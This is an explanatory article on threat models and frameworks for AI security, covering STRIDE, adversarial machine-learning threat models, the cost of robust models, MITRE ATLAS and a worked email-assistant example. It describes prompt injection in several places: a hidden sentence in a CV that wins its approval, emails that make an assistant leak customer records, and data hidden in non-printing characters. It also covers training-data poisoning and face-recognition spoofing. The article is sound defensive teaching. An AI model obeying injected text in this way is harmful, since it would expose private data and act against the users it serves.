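# Threat models, frameworks and attack demonstrations in AI security

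## What threat models, frameworks, checklists and attack demonstrations are

AI security means protecting systems that contain machine-learning models against people who want to steal from them, disrupt them or misuse them. It borrows most of its tools from ordinary computer security. A threat model describes who might attack a particular system, how and why. Frameworks are shared schemes for sorting threats and defences. In public demonstrations, researchers attack a system to show that the attack is possible. Many organisations also use checklists, which take less effort than a threat model. The practical question for anyone who runs an AI system is what a threat model would add to a general cybersecurity checklist.

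### The terms applied to one web shop

Take a small web shop that sells shoes. It keeps names, addresses and orders in a database and hands card payments to an outside company.

A threat model states what the owner of a given system wants to protect, from whom, and what that attacker wants, knows and can do. One entry for the shop might describe a stranger with a web browser and no account who wants the customer list. The stranger cannot see the shop's code but can type anything into the search field. If the shop passes typed text straight to the database, the stranger can make the database return every address it holds. This entry has the four parts of a well-written threat listed in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*: the attacker, the preconditions, what the attacker does, and the consequences for assets and users.

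People write such entries using a threat modelling method, which usually starts from a diagram of the system. *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto by fifteen practitioners, reduces the job to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough.

A framework is a published scheme for sorting threats, attacks or defences, and it contains nothing about this shop in particular. One that covers web applications would have an entry for SQL injection (SQL is the language programs use to query databases) that applies to any site with a database behind it. Two frameworks for AI come up often. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes MITRE ATLAS as a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications as a list of the most common threats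 to software built on large language models.

A checklist is a fixed list of controls or risks to go through, the same for every system. A shoe shop and a hospital using the same checklist would both check whether administrators log in with a second factor and whether anyone tests the backups.

A control is a safeguard, such as access restriction, logging or human approval. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its glossary that a *security control* is meant to keep information confidential, intact and available. The shop's control against the theft of its customer list would be the parameterised query, a database request in which typed text can never act as a command.

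A demonstration is a published attack on a real or realistic system by people who mean no harm. Here it might be a researcher's account of using the search field to extract the customer list from a test copy of the shop. One real example is the first documented case of SQL injection, in 1998, which the security company Malwarebytes credits to the researcher Jeff Forristal. A demonstration establishes that an attack can work, but not how many thieves will try it.

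In practice these tools inform one another. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's approach, advises teams to build checklists from their analysis so that they do not repeat mistakes. The signatories of the Manifesto, who include one of that article's authors, say they value finding and fixing design issues over "checkbox compliance". The two positions seem compatible, because a checklist records what earlier analysis found and so should work well for similar systems but less well for different ones. Neither position is backed by much measurement, though. Hernan and colleagues concede that there are no well-established ways to measure the quality of a threat model, and Jedrzejewski and colleagues still found no agreed benchmark in 2025.

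### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

The usual starting diagram is a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines them roughly like this:

- An external party is a person, service or data store outside the owner's direct control, such as a shopper or the payment company.
- A process is a task that receives, changes or redirects data, such as the program behind the order page.
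- A data store holds data, permanently or for a while, as the customer database does.
- A data flow is the movement of data between any of these, such as an order on its way from a shopper's browser.

Security analysts add trust boundaries to the diagram, marking where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system. The shop has one where orders arrive from the internet and probably another between the web server and the database. Both the data that crosses a boundary and its sender need checking. Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, because trust depends on what someone is being trusted to do.

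Their worked example shows how drawing the diagram can expose a problem before anyone has thought of an attack. A fictional company, Fabrikam, wants to collect accounting files from its sales staff and compute weekly reports on a server. In the first diagram, data goes into the analysis database but nobody reads it. The customer hadn't mentioned readers because it didn't see them as part of the problem, but who reads the database matters for security, so the second diagram includes a reader. It also shows the sales staff's computers as external parties, without detailing their software, because an attacker who connects to the server doesn't have to use Fabrikam's software.

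Analysts disagree about whether to examine data flows that never cross a trust boundary. A strict theorist would ignore them, since everything inside the boundary is trusted by definition. Hernan and colleagues would still examine them, with less effort, because the modeller may have wrongly assumed that the database sits on the same machine as the program that fills it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare system built on a language model, takes the theorist's approach. It divides the system into eight zones and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. That assumption is open to some doubt in a system like this, because a stranger's text may already be inside the zone.

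### STRIDE

Once the diagram is drawn, the analyst can use STRIDE to identify what can go wrong at each part of it. STRIDE is a list of six classes of threat whose initials make up the name. Each class is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder developed the list at Microsoft in 1999, according to the training company Cybrary. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls it a de facto baseline for security threat modelling.

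| Class | Property that fails | Example in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: users are who they claim to be | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity: only the right people change data, in the right ways | A buyer alters the price in an order before it reaches the server |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can plausibly deny what they did | A customer denies placing an order and the shop has no record to prove it |
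| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people see data | The search field returns other customers' addresses |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when people need it | A flood of requests takes the shop offline during a sale |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: users can do only what the owner allows | An ordinary account gains administrator rights |

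The classes that apply depend on the element. In the scheme that Hernan and colleagues set out, a process is open to all six. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external parties are open to spoofing and repudiation. The analyst checks each element in the diagram for the classes that apply to it.

This is thorough but takes a lot of work. The system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues examined at a small company has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external parties. Under the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, that makes 166 questions: 60 about processes, 21 about data stores, 81 about data flows and 4 about external parties.

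The structure seems to help people who are new to security. Adam Shostack, whose job was to help Microsoft's product teams with threat modelling, wrote that the company used to ask developers simply to brainstorm, and found that brainstorming works much better with some structure. But Microsoft warns that STRIDE does not replace thinking like an attacker, which includes questioning the design's assumptions, and that a team relying only on its six classes may miss important flaws.

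### What is different about AI systems

A large language model is a program trained on a lot of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Much of its security is familiar because it runs on servers, behind logins and alongside databases, but four things are less familiar.

The most important difference from conventional software, such as a web shop, is that a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Parameterised queries work because a database engine treats commands and data differently, which lets a developer enforce a separation that a language model doesn't make. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and the model may comply with a hidden sentence in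 a candidate's CV telling it to approve the CV. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the same cause. Developers have responded by training models to rank their instructions above text from third parties, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes as "a preference, not a partition". David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and advises owners to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

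STRIDE can accommodate this if its categories are applied loosely. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of software that runs agents, classifies it as tampering because untrusted text enters the prompt and the model treats it as a trusted instruction. However, the audit had to split tampering into two categories, because the attacker's data crosses one boundary where a program assembles the prompt and another where a program carries out the model's requests. An analyst who draws the model as an ordinary process with one arrow going in could easily miss the first boundary, because the diagram doesn't show the prompt being assembled.

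A model's behaviour is also learned, so there are no hand-written rules to check line by line, and it can vary between runs on the same input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. A tester therefore learns little from seeing an attack fail once, so researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal.

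Attackers can also get in through the training data and any models from outside suppliers. Publishers of large training sets sometimes distribute them as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. An attacker can also offer a model with a hidden behaviour, and researchers have found that such behaviours can persist after the company that adopts the model trains it further. The web shop has a similar problem with other people's code, but scanning a model's files for known flaws will not reveal what the model has learned to do.

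Finally, an agent is a language model that can turn text into actions through tools, for example by sending mail or running code. According to David C, the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Rijo cites independent researcher Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is dangerous when it can see private data, reads content from unvetted people, and can send information to outsiders.

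The main attacks on AI systems have fairly settled names:

- In prompt injection, a model obeys as an instruction some text that its developers meant it to read as data; the injection is indirect when the text arrives in content such as an email or a web page.
- A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has forbidden.
- In poisoning, an attacker changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
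- In evasion, an attacker changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, as when an altered stop sign registers as a speed limit; such an input is an adversarial example.
- In model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, an attacker works out a model's design or its learned parameters, typically by sending it many queries.
- In membership inference, an attacker finds out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data.

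In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. People often confuse the two. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems.

### An email assistant

Suppose a company gives its customer-service staff an assistant built on a language model from an outside supplier. The assistant can read incoming email and attachments, look up customer records, open web pages and send email. If asked to handle a complaint about a late parcel, it would read the message, find the order, open the courier's tracking page and reply.

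A data flow diagram of this assistant shows the staff, the model's supplier, the owners of the web pages and anyone who emails the company as external parties. The data stores are the mailbox and the customer records. There are at least three processes: a program that assembles the prompt, the model itself, and a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. One trust boundary lies where a stranger's email joins the staff member's request in the prompt. Another lies where the model's output becomes a database look-up or an outgoing message.

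All three of Willison's conditions hold. The customer records are private, the emails and web pages are untrusted, and sending email is a way to get information out. Opening web pages may be another, since a web address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site.

Systems much like this one exist. The small company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied uses language models to process customers' emails and PDF attachments and to generate market reports, and *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes companies as rapidly adopting agents that sort and act on email. Researchers have also built test versions, such as *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), which simulates an assistant with tools for reading and sending mail. Its attacker controls the sender, subject and body fields of an incoming email but cannot impersonate the user, alter other people's messages in transit or break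 into the account. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, assumes a similar attacker, who knows the published injection techniques but has no access to the model's internals and can only write and send emails.

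## Theory: what a threat model for an AI system must state

The attackers in the two test papers on email assistants can do little besides write emails. Such limits on an attacker determine what a test of the assistant can prove. Researchers have argued for about twenty years over how to choose these limits, mostly for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail.

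### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, which monitors network traffic and flags possible break-ins.

- Influence: in a causative attack the attacker alters the training data, and in an exploratory one they only probe the finished model.
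- Specificity: a targeted attacker needs one particular break-in to pass, while an indiscriminate one is content with any.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets a break-in accepted as normal traffic. An availability attack produces so many mistakes, false alarms included, that the owner may switch the detector off.

The same paper gives an early example of what can be calculated once the attacker is described exactly. A very simple detector represents each piece of traffic as a point, draws a sphere of fixed size around the average of the normal points, and flags everything outside. It then retrains on whatever it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept one particular point that now lies outside, knows everything about the detector, and supplies all the new traffic. Their best strategy is to keep placing points on the edge of the sphere nearest the target, so that the average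 drifts that way. If the starting average came from N ordinary points, moving the sphere's centre by r times its radius takes at least N(eʳ − 1) attack points, where e is about 2.718. With 1,000 ordinary points, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the centre one radius and about 6,400 to move it two. Nobody would deploy such a detector, but the result gives the minimum number of points the attack needs, which an owner can act on.

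Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2018) rearranged these ideas under the headings that most later work uses: the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

In describing the attacker's goal, they add privacy to integrity and availability. They also distinguish attackers who need one specific wrong answer from those who need only some wrong answer.

An attacker's knowledge has four components: the training data, the input features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the parameters (the numbers produced by training). A white-box attacker has all four. A grey-box attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, and can gather similar data to train a stand-in model for preparing attacks. A black-box attacker can only send queries, though Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something about the system. For example, someone trying to evade a malware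 detector must at least know what kind of detector it is, because adding code that never runs will not fool one that watches programs as they run.

An attacker's capability covers which data they can change and under what constraints. For example, a malware author can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage.

Once all three are fixed, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem in which the attacker searches the permitted changes for the one that best serves the goal, given what they know. Biggio and Roli recommend solving it for attackers of increasing strength and plotting the classifier's accuracy against attack strength. A classifier that is slightly more accurate than another when nobody attacks it may collapse at a much lower attack strength, and a test at a single strength could miss this.

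Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, listed what the best-studied attacks require. Some of their entries, in simplified form, are:

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by changed labels | Training data, sometimes the parameters | Change training labels | Availability |
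| White-box evasion | Inputs of the kind the model receives, and the parameters | Change an input | Integrity |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs of the kind the model receives | Change an input, sometimes see the output | Integrity |
| Model stealing | Sometimes inputs of the kind the model receives | Send inputs and see outputs | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | The record in question | Send inputs and see outputs | Confidentiality |

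A system's owner can compare each row with their own system. If outsiders cannot change the training labels, the first row applies only to attacks by insiders and suppliers. A general checklist would list poisoning whether or not outsiders had that access.

### Claims that an attack could refute

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. The threat model specifies the conditions under which the defence should hold and exactly what the defence guarantees. Without one, the paper argues, a proposed defence is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

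Suppose a company says only that its image classifier is robust. Taken literally, the claim covers all attackers, including one who alters the model's stored parameters, so it is false. If the company doesn't mean the claim literally, it can respond to any successful attack, such as a researcher fooling the classifier with stickers, by saying that it never meant to include that kind of attack. Many checklist items also can't be disproved by a successful attack. For example, an owner can truthfully tick "we filter incoming email for malicious content" even after an attack has got through the filter.

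When a claim about a defence has limits, critics have to respect them too. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance. An attack that is small on a different measure does not disprove that claim, though it may usefully show that the defence has little practical value.

For classifiers the limit is usually a bound on how far the attacker may move an input. This gives a precise measure of robustness, the average worst-case loss:

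> E over (x, y) from 𝒳 of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) < ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The distribution of inputs to the model is 𝒳, and E is the average over that distribution. The attacker replaces x with x′, and the distance between them, D(x, x′), must not exceed the perturbation bound ε (epsilon). The trained model is f, so f(x′) is its output for the altered input, and the loss L grows as that output gets worse. The formula therefore gives the greatest loss the attacker can cause within the bound, averaged over inputs. A common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a bound of 8 would then let the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 steps.

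The "max" is there because attackers look for the worst case, which random testing tends to miss. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker may be able to find it directly. The maximum is usually too hard to compute, so testers run the best attacks they have and report the damage. A weak attack makes a defence look better than it is, which is why Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

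How much knowledge a threat model assumes the attacker has is partly a matter of convention. Under Kerckhoffs' principle (1883), defenders assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Modern encryption follows it, with public algorithms and secret keys. Barreno and colleagues likewise assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm. They thought hiding the features might be realistic for a system with few deployments, but were unsure how much an owner would gain by hiding the training data.

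Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it. Random numbers meet both conditions if the system draws new ones for each input. A single random vector that the system always adds to its output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows the expected output can subtract it from the actual output to recover the vector. Hidden wording in a language model's prompt also looks like a poor secret, because the model can repeat it.

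A threat model can overstate what an attacker knows or can do. If a social network filters forbidden images and bans users the first time they try to post one, an attacker with full knowledge of the filter and unlimited tries is unrealistic. However, a defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box attacker with the same ability to change inputs, and the reverse does not hold. Assuming too much knowledge is therefore safer than assuming too little, although it can lead a system's owner to reject a cheap defence that would have been good enough.

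### Toy games and realistic attackers

The social network example comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which compares a threat model to the rules of a game between attacker and defender. According to the paper, the rules should be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack or defence always wins. They should also be motivated by at least one real system that somebody would plausibly attack under those rules.

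The rules differ most in what the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker has to start from an input they did not choose, and nobody may be able to see that it has changed.
- Content-preserving change: the attacker again starts from a given input but may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers only want to see the fight.
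- Non-suspicious input: the attacker can create anything that would seem ordinary to a person, such as a television advert with a concealed command for a voice assistant.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker can create anything that carries a required payload. Spam still has to advertise and malware still has to work.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker can submit anything at all, as a thief can when trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

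A threat model should also state who moves first. If attackers must commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples and train a model on them. If the defender moves first, the model has to withstand any attack devised afterwards. Several methods for detecting adversarial examples failed once attackers took them into account. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have prevented some of these failures, since the papers hadn't specified which of these situations they addressed. Attackers and defenders may also take repeated turns. Spammers and filter makers continually adapt to each other, so a filter that catches a currently popular trick, such as deliberate misspelling, is useful even if it only works for a while.

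By these standards, Gilmer and colleagues argued, most research on defences against adversarial examples concerned "toy games". Nearly all the papers they surveyed gave the attacker a randomly chosen image and permission to change it slightly. They looked for a real product where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from the original input, and found none. Papers often described a subtly altered stop sign that confuses self-driving cars, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. An attacker could also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which they call the test set attack. Many of the proposed defences made this attack easier because they increased the error rate on unaltered inputs.

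They also tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits under different rules. When they changed only the background, leaving the digits perfectly readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, taking a median of six tries and requiring no knowledge of the model. The defence's claims covered neither attack, so by Carlini's rule neither one broke it. But the experiment shows that a defence against small changes was of little use against an attacker free to make large ones.

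Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change game is highly limited and does not match real threats. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails in it will almost certainly fail in more realistic games too. Success in the game proves little, but its exact rules let researchers compare results.

This seems right whenever the realistic attacker can do everything the toy attacker can do and more, as when the attacker uploads image files of their own choosing. It is less clear when the attacker's input must pass through a camera, because they can't set individual pixels. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined machine-learning systems with millions of users and reported that most of the relevant attackers could not make such small changes to the inputs, but had cruder methods that were just as hard to stop. The owner of such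 a system may learn little from a poor score in the toy game about which attacks to expect.

Goodfellow also disagreed with part of the paper he wrote with Gilmer. He thought the overall number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He also thought developers should balance ordinary accuracy and robustness by estimating the conditions of actual use, including how often an attacker is present.

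### The cost of a defence

Gilmer's paper gives one such estimate, taken from earlier work by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who compared an undefended image classifier with two trained with different defenses. One of the defended models was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other was never the best choice, even though it was more robust than the undefended model and more accurate on ordinary images than the first defended model.

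Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the trade-off into a formula. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the owner gives up by switching to a robust model. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. The expected cost per input is then:

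> Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp
>
> Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The break-even point is where the two are equal. Cancelling what they share and collecting terms gives:

> cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

On the left is what the robust model saves on attacks, and on the right is what it loses through extra mistakes on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

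> z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = A × p. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% attacks, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points. A robust model that is less than 94.05% accurate would cause more harm than it prevents.

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error (cₙ = 1 and cₐ = 10), the top of the fraction is 10 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the bottom is 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09. The limit rises to about 0.087, so the owner could accept a loss of about 8.7 points, down to an accuracy of about 86.3%. Raff and colleagues think such unequal costs are realistic. A lender can often recover money from an honest customer whose loan it should have refused, but not from a fraudster who has moved the money abroad.

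The answer is about as sensitive to p as to the cost of an attack. If only one input in a thousand is an attack, the limit in the ten-to-one case drops back to 0.94 points. The formula is therefore not much help to an owner who can't estimate the fraction of inputs that will be attacks to within a factor of ten.

Robust models are also more expensive to train. Raff and colleagues cite work in which robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. If all errors cost the same, a robust model saves money only if one error costs more than the extra training cost per input divided by (A × p − z). Suppose the robust version costs an extra $100,000 to train, handles a million inputs before it is replaced and loses half a point of accuracy. The extra cost is 10 cents per input and A × p − z is 0.0045, so each error would have to cost more than about $22.

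Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. Their calculation is sound, but the conclusion depends on their own judgement of how likely each attack is, which should instead be estimated from surveys and incident records. The formula also treats p as fixed, but attackers whose every attempt works have a reason to come back. They sensibly advise having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, which puts an upper limit on p. They also suggest cheaper obstacles outside the model, such as requiring a credit card to sign up.

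Attackers have costs as well. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno's group linked its classes of attack to the costs of both attacker and defender, and Grosse and colleagues propose cost as an extra dimension of threat models. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Perfect security is usually out of reach, so the defender tries to make an attack cost more than it brings in. A threat model should therefore weigh the attacker's gain against the resources they need. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, even attackers with full knowledge seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so cutting off a user after several suspicious inputs would make attacks more expensive. Many of the weaknesses lay in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, which a threat model of any one model would have missed.

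### When the attacker writes free text

The perturbation bound has no obvious equivalent for language models. In *Position*, which argues that research on attacks against language models is making little progress, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why the bound made some sense for images. The right answer depended on the input, so turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog also changed the right answer and was not an interesting attack. A jailbreak seeks output that is forbidden whatever the user types, so there is no natural reason to limit changes to the prompt. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise finds that threat models for language models do not limit the distance between the original and modified inputs.

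Dropping the bound brings back the problem of trivial falsification. If any input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, then asking the model to repeat harmful text the user has just supplied counts too. Rando and colleagues accept loosely defined attacks as evidence when the potential harm is clear, but want researchers who seek scientific understanding to work on smaller, well-defined problems.

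One candidate is a limit on how odd the text may look. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) admits only attacks whose perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence of words is, stays below a threshold in a short sliding window. It also counts the computation each attack needs. The perplexity limit rules out the gibberish that some automated attacks produce, but it would do little to protect the email assistant, because an injection can be a polite sentence in ordinary English.

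Threat models for agents usually let the attacker write any text but limit where the attacker can put it. *SecInfer* (2025), which presents a defence against prompt injection, assumes an attacker who knows the user's task, the model's parameters and every detail of the defence, but who can only add text to the data that the model processes. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's instruction or the model itself. Assuming that the attacker knows the defence follows Kerckhoffs' principle. The system's owner can check the limits on where the attacker can write against a diagram of the system.

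A threat model for an AI system also needs to separate the attacker's access to the model from their knowledge of the particular task, such as the file names and addresses involved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) makes this distinction. A stranger who writes to the company might have a copy of the same model and still not know what a staff member will ask the assistant to do that morning. Most published attacks assume only modest access to the model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 37 works on attacks and found that 28 assumed only black-box access.

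Gilmer's demand for realism also reappears in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which objects to earlier work that let the attacker rewrite the agent's environment at will. Giving the attacker that much control helps in testing a defence, but it overstates what an outsider can do to somebody else's mailbox.

The last part of a threat model is the attacker's goal, which is easier to specify for agents than for chatbots because people can disagree about whether a text is harmful but not about whether an email was sent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an email and calendar assistant. The attacker can send messages and invitations containing text, images and attachments, and might want to extract private data or send mail in the user's name, for example to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert. The paper doesn't treat the user as an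 attacker, because the assistant can't do anything the user couldn't already do.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) turns this kind of description into definitions precise enough for computer-checked proofs. It covers agents that fix a plan from the user's request before reading anything from outsiders, and a trusted monitor allows or refuses each use of a tool. The paper compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys outsiders' text. The real agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker distinguish only secrets that the attacker could also have distinguished by sending some message to the reference agent.

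This standard correctly handles cases that a simple ban on leaks gets wrong. Suppose a user lets the assistant send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar is harmless by this standard, since the attacker could have got it by asking for a meeting. If the assistant can also see a password reset code, an injection that makes it send the code is a leak, because no honest request would have produced it.

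Dongol proves that such an agent is secure if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. The proof holds for any injection text, but it assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

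This restriction makes an assistant considerably less useful. An assistant that loses the ability to send mail after reading an email cannot reply to it, and the definition doesn't count this as a failure. The alternative is to require the user's approval. If that approval permits the next email whatever it contains, an injection can use it to send a message the attacker chose. Requiring approval of the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

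The standard covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes the user's files would not count. It also ignores how much an attacker learns at once. If the reference agent would tell a stranger whether a single guess at a secret is right, an injection that reveals the entire secret passes, because for any two possible secrets, some guess could have told them apart. The standard also does not apply to agents that choose each step as they go, and the customer-service assistant may well be one.

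Its owner can still make a claim of the kind that Carlini and colleagues ask for:

> An attacker who can email the company and publish web pages, and who knows the model, the prompt and all the defences, cannot make the assistant send any detail of a customer's record to anyone outside the company. The exceptions are that customer, the model's supplier, and the courier, who receives only the parcel number.

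The exceptions serve the same purpose as Dongol's reference agent, since they list what the assistant discloses when nobody is attacking it. Writing them down also forces the owner to notice that the supplier receives every record the model reads.

To test the claim, the owner could add an invented customer with a unique phone number to a test copy of the system, have skilled people attack it by email and web page, and watch the outgoing mail and web requests. If the phone number reaches an unlisted recipient even once, the claim is false. The testers should also look for disguised copies, because *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a drafted reply that hides data in non-printing characters. The claim does not cover attacks that delete emails or send a colleague a false request without customer data, so an owner who worries about those needs separate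 claims.

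## The main frameworks and how each sorts threats

The owner of the email assistant can now state what a stranger must not be able to make it do, but still has to work out how a stranger might try. Frameworks help by listing attacks and weaknesses that other people have already found. Five come up often for AI systems. MITRE ATLAS lists things attackers do, two Top 10 lists from OWASP name risks in applications, NIST's taxonomy defines classes of attack on machine learning, and MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides a system into layers. None of them is mainly a control baseline, which lists an organisation's duties.

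The frameworks are easier to compare when applied to the same event. A stranger emails a company a message containing a hidden instruction. When an employee asks the company's AI assistant to handle the message, the assistant follows the instruction, looks up a customer's record and sends it to the stranger.

### Attackers' actions: MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, an earlier catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. Both come from MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and others, and took its present name in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*. At the relaunch, ATLAS had 30 techniques and 13 case studies, and 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021).

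A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one step of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue, *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics, ordered roughly from reconnaissance to final impact. All but two have counterparts in ATT&CK. The exceptions are AI model access, which covers every way of reaching a model, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practise on. The catalogue divides the tactics into 101 techniques and 77 narrower sub-techniques. It also lists 37 mitigations, each linked to the techniques it works against.

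The case studies show how these parts fit together, because each one breaks an attack into steps and gives every step a technique and a tactic. In one, two people in China fooled the face recognition service of the Shanghai tax office and collected $77 million through fraudulent invoices. In shortened form, the steps are:

1. Reconnaissance: they bought personal details and sharp photographs of faces on a black market.
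2. Resource development: they registered accounts in the victims' names, bought modified phones, and obtained a virtual camera app and software that makes a still photograph blink.
3. AI model access: they used the app to show the resulting video to the face recognition service.
4. Initial access: the service accepted the video as the victim's face.
5. Impact: they sent invoices to supposed clients from inside the tax system.

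Only steps 3 and 4 involve the model. Someone who saw the attack purely as evasion would look for a better face recogniser, but the full sequence shows that defenders could also check the phone or the new accounts.

The same technique can serve different tactics. MITRE files evasion under initial access in the tax case, under defence evasion in the case where Palo Alto Networks researchers got malicious traffic past their own company's detector, and under impact in the case where a Berkeley group made commercial translation services produce vulgar output. To judge whether evasion matters to a system, an analyst therefore needs to know what an attacker would gain from it there.

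Outsiders can propose entries to the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations for their work on it, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several large banks. Such contributors see many attacks, but the AI systems they see are probably not a representative sample.

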